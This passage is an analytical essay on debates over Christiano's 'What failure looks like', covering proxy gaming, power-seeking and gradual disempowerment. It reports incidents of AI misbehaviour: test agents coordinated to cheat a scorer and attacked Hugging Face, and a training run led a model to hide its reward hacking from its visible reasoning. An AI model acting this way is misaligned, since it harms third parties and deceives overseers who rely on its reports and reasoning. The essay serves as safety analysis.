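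The cookie argument also applies to Part II, because Christiano too expects dangerous systems to behave well at first. One commenter replied that the relevant behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument can justify concern before there is any data. In his talk, Christiano put the chance of such outcomes at tens of percent. His position is easier to test than the commenter suggested, because he also predicted that clear experimental evidence would probably come first if the problems were real. He disagrees with Barnett and colleagues mainly about what happens when developers fix a fault. If they penalise a system for disabling a server, it may learn to leave servers alone or to make sure nobody records the damage. Christiano thought it unclear which of the two training would teach.

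### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other between 7 and 13 July, though they were supposed to be isolated. They found a general way to cheat on the tasks within four hours, then spent days working together on ways to make the automated scorer accept it. About 700 of them joined the attack.

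Most of the agents that attacked wanted to learn more about the scorer, because they believed it would check how they had reached their answers. Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed they were after the answers. She was also struck by how readily they helped each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Some risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, often under pressure from others, and they took on shared work that brought them no benefit. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part, and the LessWrong copy of the report quotes it.

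Hundreds of these agents cooperated on a project that nobody had assigned, without any binding agreement. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems need such agreements to act together. It bears less on Ngo's main objection, because he was thinking of powerful systems with much to lose and rivals ready to stop them, while these agents had little to lose beyond a test result. They were also working on similar tasks under the same scorer, so their interests coincided more than those of competing companies' systems might.

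The attack is weaker evidence for influence-seeking. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats it as a textbook case of an AI trying to succeed at its task by means its creators didn't intend. That makes these agents much more like Maxwell's boat than like Christiano's patient influence-seekers, although, unlike the boat, they reasoned about their examiner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that agents can be dangerous in large numbers without a stable hidden goal, because a strong desire for reward in one particular setting can make many of them fail together. This account fits less well with the agents that wanted to make the "swarm" more capable in general, even where their own scores gained nothing, which is closer to seeking influence for a group. The evidence comes from a brief investigation of a period that OpenAI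 defined, and one commenter on LessWrong criticised the company for giving access on restrictive terms.

Cotra calls the attack "a major warning shot". Christiano had feared that no medium-sized warning would come, but only if people handled small failures well, which they had not done here. Cotra recalls that six months earlier the typical known case was a single agent cheating on its own test, and a much larger version of the same behaviour followed. She thinks this may be the last clear warning, because later agents might try to hide from human investigators. These agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. In his talk, Christiano worried that if developers responded to such an incident by simply training their systems never to repeat it, the systems might learn that half-measures fail and that any future attempt has to be bigger.

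## Whether AI will serve measurable goals at the expense of real ones, or already does

The agents that attacked Hugging Face went to great lengths to satisfy an automated scorer. Part I describes what could happen if much of society worked that way. AI systems would pursue profits, approval ratings and crime figures, and nobody would be able to check whether the numbers reflected reality.

### From crime figures to crime

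Christiano starts with two ways of getting results without much understanding. One is to try many things and repeat whatever works. The other is to build a model that predicts the result of each action, then choose the one with the best predicted result. Both need results that come back quickly and can be measured. Machine learning does both on an enormous scale, so it helps a campaign win votes much more than it helps a voter decide.

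Police, for example, want less crime, but they can only count the crimes they know about, so they use reported crime as a proxy. At first the two fall together, because catching burglars lowers both. But discouraging people from reporting burglaries also lowers the reported figure. In a comment under Christiano's essay, Donald Hobson imagined an AI that does this by making the report form longer. He thought people would soon notice and forbid it, and would have to patch the system many times before it found a trick they missed. He found this reassuring, and expected such systems to be no worse than modern capitalism. But people can only patch the tricks they notice, so the hidden ones remain. Once AI takes over the patching too, as Christiano expects, people will judge the results by some other figure, such as how safe citizens say they feel.

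American police forces have gone through the early stages of this without AI. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, a system for tracking crime and police activity that affects officers' pay and promotion. Cities became much safer at first, but officers then began to misreport crimes to keep the numbers down. One year, New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. If the police had recorded every crime at the start, then for every 100 crimes back then, 60 were still happening but only 20 were being recorded.

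Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are rough. They support the claim that proxies stop tracking real goals when people are under pressure to improve them, but crime still fell a lot, and people found out about the misreporting. Clarke worries that tampering by AI would be harder to catch, because people can't easily see how machine learning systems reach their decisions. Rohin Shah replied that people can see even less of what goes on in a human brain, so replacing individual officers with AI need not make policing less transparent, though replacing a whole police department with one system might.

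### Whether the problem is new

Christiano writes that AI will amplify social forces that already favour measurable goals. Two readers agreed that the problem was old but drew opposite conclusions.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, asked whether Christiano was predicting a catastrophe or just describing "current events". He thought the problem had been bad well before machine learning made it much worse, and that civilisation had little ability left to get anything it couldn't measure quickly. He wrote that even on LessWrong it was nearly impossible to win people over with a concern that nobody could measure. He also saw something like Part II in algorithms and companies that gain attention and use it to gain more. He asked what one should do next if all this had already happened, and John Maxwell suggested getting a job at a company that controls an important algorithm.

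Tobias Baumann thought the age of the problem was a reason to doubt that AI would make it worse. Organisations have always chased what is easy to measure, and companies have always sought influence, but societies can usually keep this in check to some degree. Baumann regarded trouble with hard-to-measure goals as a limitation of current machine learning, which a generally intelligent system should be able to overcome. He suggested it might be best to give up "tales of doom" altogether.

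Christiano agreed that AI need not favour measurable goals. But he said that "machine learning" mostly meant a few techniques that try things and do more of what works, and that he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with them. He added that getting past this limitation would, in a real sense, require solving alignment. His reply explains why AI might shift the balance towards measurable goals, though it also makes Part I depend on one family of techniques. Maxwell asked why the same techniques couldn't be used to find better measurements, by trying many and keeping those that generalise best, but nobody answered him. One difficulty is that comparing the measurements requires some other way of telling what they are supposed to measure.

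Pace's summary includes an entry for Mowshowitz, which calls it an open question how far civilisation is already collapsing for these reasons. It leaves out Baumann's question. Both treat the problem as old, but Mowshowitz's version makes Christiano's story more alarming, while Baumann's makes it less so. Mowshowitz also offers an impression of the decline rather than a measurement. If the decline began before machine learning, it had other causes, and it is hard to say how much AI has added.

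### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

Grue_Slinky made a more systematic case against Part I in a separate post in December 2019, which Pace credits in his last entry. The post begins with George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to a large class of planning problems. Dantzig used it to plan his diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The recommendation included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

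Grue_Slinky thought that people usually try new tools on everything, quickly notice where they fail, and keep using them where they work. Computers can't calculate love or justice, but people haven't stopped caring about either. Grue_Slinky also saw no sign of Part I by the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already in wide use and the trouble should appear gradually. Finally, Grue_Slinky could see no reason to single out measurability among the weaknesses of deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind modern AI. Deep learning also needs a lot of data, so it might advance the study of individual markets faster than the study of whole economies, where a country's GDP supplies a few hundred data points at most. It is also weak at learning causes. Grue_Slinky suspected that one could write a story of things going wrong for any of these weaknesses.

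One commenter replied that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, and that history offers little evidence about such a world. The commenter saw early evidence in the disputes over biased AI, because nobody can measure whether a system is fair. The commenter expected deep learning to overcome the other weaknesses, and thought that getting AI to do what people mean was the most likely to fail. A second commenter pointed out that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, so he could read its answer before anyone bought the vinegar, but a system that acts on its own may do something unexpected before anyone notices. This commenter cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who blames social media algorithms for making people's views more extreme, since people with extreme views are easier to predict and so click more reliably. The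 commenter noted, though, that Facebook had reportedly changed its system.

The reply about autonomy is the strongest of these. Dantzig's case also differs because anyone can see what is wrong with 500 gallons of vinegar, while Part I is about results that people can't judge. The 90% threshold answers the historical objection, but it means that almost nothing that happens before it is reached can count against the story. The evidence from fairness is debatable. Clarke cites American policing algorithms that are biased against people of colour, but Shah wasn't sure that people would, on reflection, prefer the alternative of more crime, higher costs and only human bias.

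Pace writes that further evidence could come from asking how often people have lost control of earlier technologies, and to what extent machine learning has had such problems so far. Grue_Slinky had already given tentative answers to both questions, and they counted against Part I. Pace leaves out those answers and the objection about measurability, so his entry reads as though Grue_Slinky were proposing research.

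### Capable systems with the wrong goal

In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Ngo (2021) called Part I a highly exceptional claim that rested on half a blog post and Clarke's follow-up. To profit from extortion, a company's AI would have to predict whether a scheme would be caught months later, and Ngo asked how anyone could train it to do that. A police AI would have to stop independent surveys from revealing the true level of crime. Ngo argued that narrow systems that learn by trial and error couldn't do these things, and that systems with enough general understanding to do them could probably also learn to pursue vague goals, as people do when someone explains a goal to them. Ngo thought that if such systems deceived people instead, the danger would be the familiar one of misaligned agents, and Part I would add nothing to it.

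Christiano replied that the systems in Part I are neither narrow nor without goals, a correction that a reader later offered to Pace. People are the ones who work by trial and error, because they don't understand the systems and can only choose between them by their results. This refutes half of Ngo's argument, but leaves open what goal a capable system would learn.

Ngo expected a system trained on many kinds of instruction to learn to follow instructions, a goal with no strong bias towards what is measurable. Christiano thought it could just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. The two goals lead to much the same behaviour until the system is good at fooling people, after which, as Ngo acknowledged, aiming for high ratings earns higher scores.

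In his best counterargument, Ngo distinguished measurements used to train a system from those used to check it in use. Training needs a huge number of measurements, so each must take few resources. Checks can take far more, and Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines spending years on the effects of the most powerful AI systems. A system that had never trained on these checks would have had little chance to learn to game them. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two kinds of measurement, because developers would look for training methods that also did well on the checks. Collecting 10,000 past examples of year-long plans seemed realistic to him. Even resource-intensive checks show only how things look to the people doing them.

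By the end, Ngo was much more sympathetic to the argument, and he later removed the section on Part I from one copy of his post. Christiano agreed that the essay had hardly explored how goals carry over from training to new situations, though the outcome depends on it. He put the chance of a good result, if people really tried, at between 25% and 75%.

### Whether people could still put it right

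Even if AI did learn such goals, people might notice and recover. In the thread under the essay, Shah somewhat expected this to happen by default. He thought Christiano seemed to assume in Part I that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, when people would naturally use AI to improve it. Carl Shulman thought a half-controlled society would not last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse damage such as Facebook's manipulation of its users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to do this, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. The user SoerenMind objected that AI with slightly wrong aims might also aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. People could rely on its solutions if they could check them, but then supervising AI would be fairly easy anyway. Pace included none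 of this, so his summary does not cover whether people could use AI to repair the damage.

Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could prevent a repair, and found historical precedents for them.

| Mechanism | How it works | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Anyone who gives up AI falls behind | Farming communities displaced hunter-gatherers |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from AI lobby against controls | Oil companies lobbied against European climate laws |
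| Ambiguity | The figures look good, so people disagree about whether anything is wrong | Trade with the British at first made the Māori richer |
| Dependency | People lose the skills to manage without AI | Farmers could no longer feed themselves by foraging |
| Opposition | AI hides the problem or resists correction | British settlers in New Zealand turned to deception, confiscation and war |

Clarke thinks the colonization of New Zealand comes closest to Part I of Christiano's post. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Each tribe gained by selling land for guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money, and the added land brought more settlers. By 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future. Shah found the analogy surprisingly good. He thought dependency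 and opposition were the main reasons to expect people to get stuck.

However, the British had aims of their own and fought for them, which Part I does not seem to require of AI. One critic checked whether any mechanism on Clarke's list could last without power-seeking AI. Competition and ambiguity might delay a repair, but the critic saw no reason they would prevent one for centuries. Regulatory capture is mainly a problem with the people who own the AI. Dependency need not be permanent if people can improve the systems they depend on, as YouTube did when it modified a recommendation system that originally maximised clicks. The only remaining mechanism is opposition by the AI itself, which is a form of power-seeking.

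Christiano largely agreed, and told this critic that misaligned power-seeking was the main way the problem becomes permanent. Without it, he thought, AI that was poor at hard-to-measure tasks such as improving governance would be more of a missed opportunity, like the failures of an education system. This makes Part I mostly an account of how people hand over power they can't later get back, and means that, like Part II, it depends on the disputed claim that training produces AI that seeks power. One commenter objected that stories about power-seeking and deception need extra assumptions, and that a disaster can happen without them.

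Jan Kulveit, who offered reasons for cautious optimism as a commenter in 2019, makes a fuller case for such a disaster with colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society without hostile AI or any single great advance in AI's abilities. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them, for example as workers and taxpayers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and votes and consumer choices have less effect on them. Even if AI systems obeyed their owners, companies and governments that no longer need most of the population could resist change.

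*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Ngo had already given a reason to doubt this. A slow catastrophe leaves time to respond, and he expected unprecedented harm to bring unprecedented support for stopping it. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can avoid the outcome, but only with international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes to society. Competition between countries, the first of Clarke's mechanisms, makes all three harder.

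### Google's hidden shortcuts

None of these disputes has much measured evidence, but Google has published a small, clear example of a proxy diverging from its goal. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

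Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone who judged it by its reasoning would have thought it was taking far fewer shortcuts. But signs of hacking in its actual solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

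If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the model hacked 126 times at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in its reasoning fell only slightly, from about 89 to 80, while the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Training could have favoured reasoning that left out the penalised words without the model intending to hide anything.

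The same thing happened with New York's crime figures, where pressure to improve the reports made them less truthful. Dragan and Popa cite the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But this was one small run that contributed to no production model, and it is far from society losing control. Google's researchers could still inspect the solutions, compare the two runs and understand what had gone wrong. This was the kind of independent check Ngo was counting on, and it worked. In Part I, people have no such check left, or need another AI system to interpret it.
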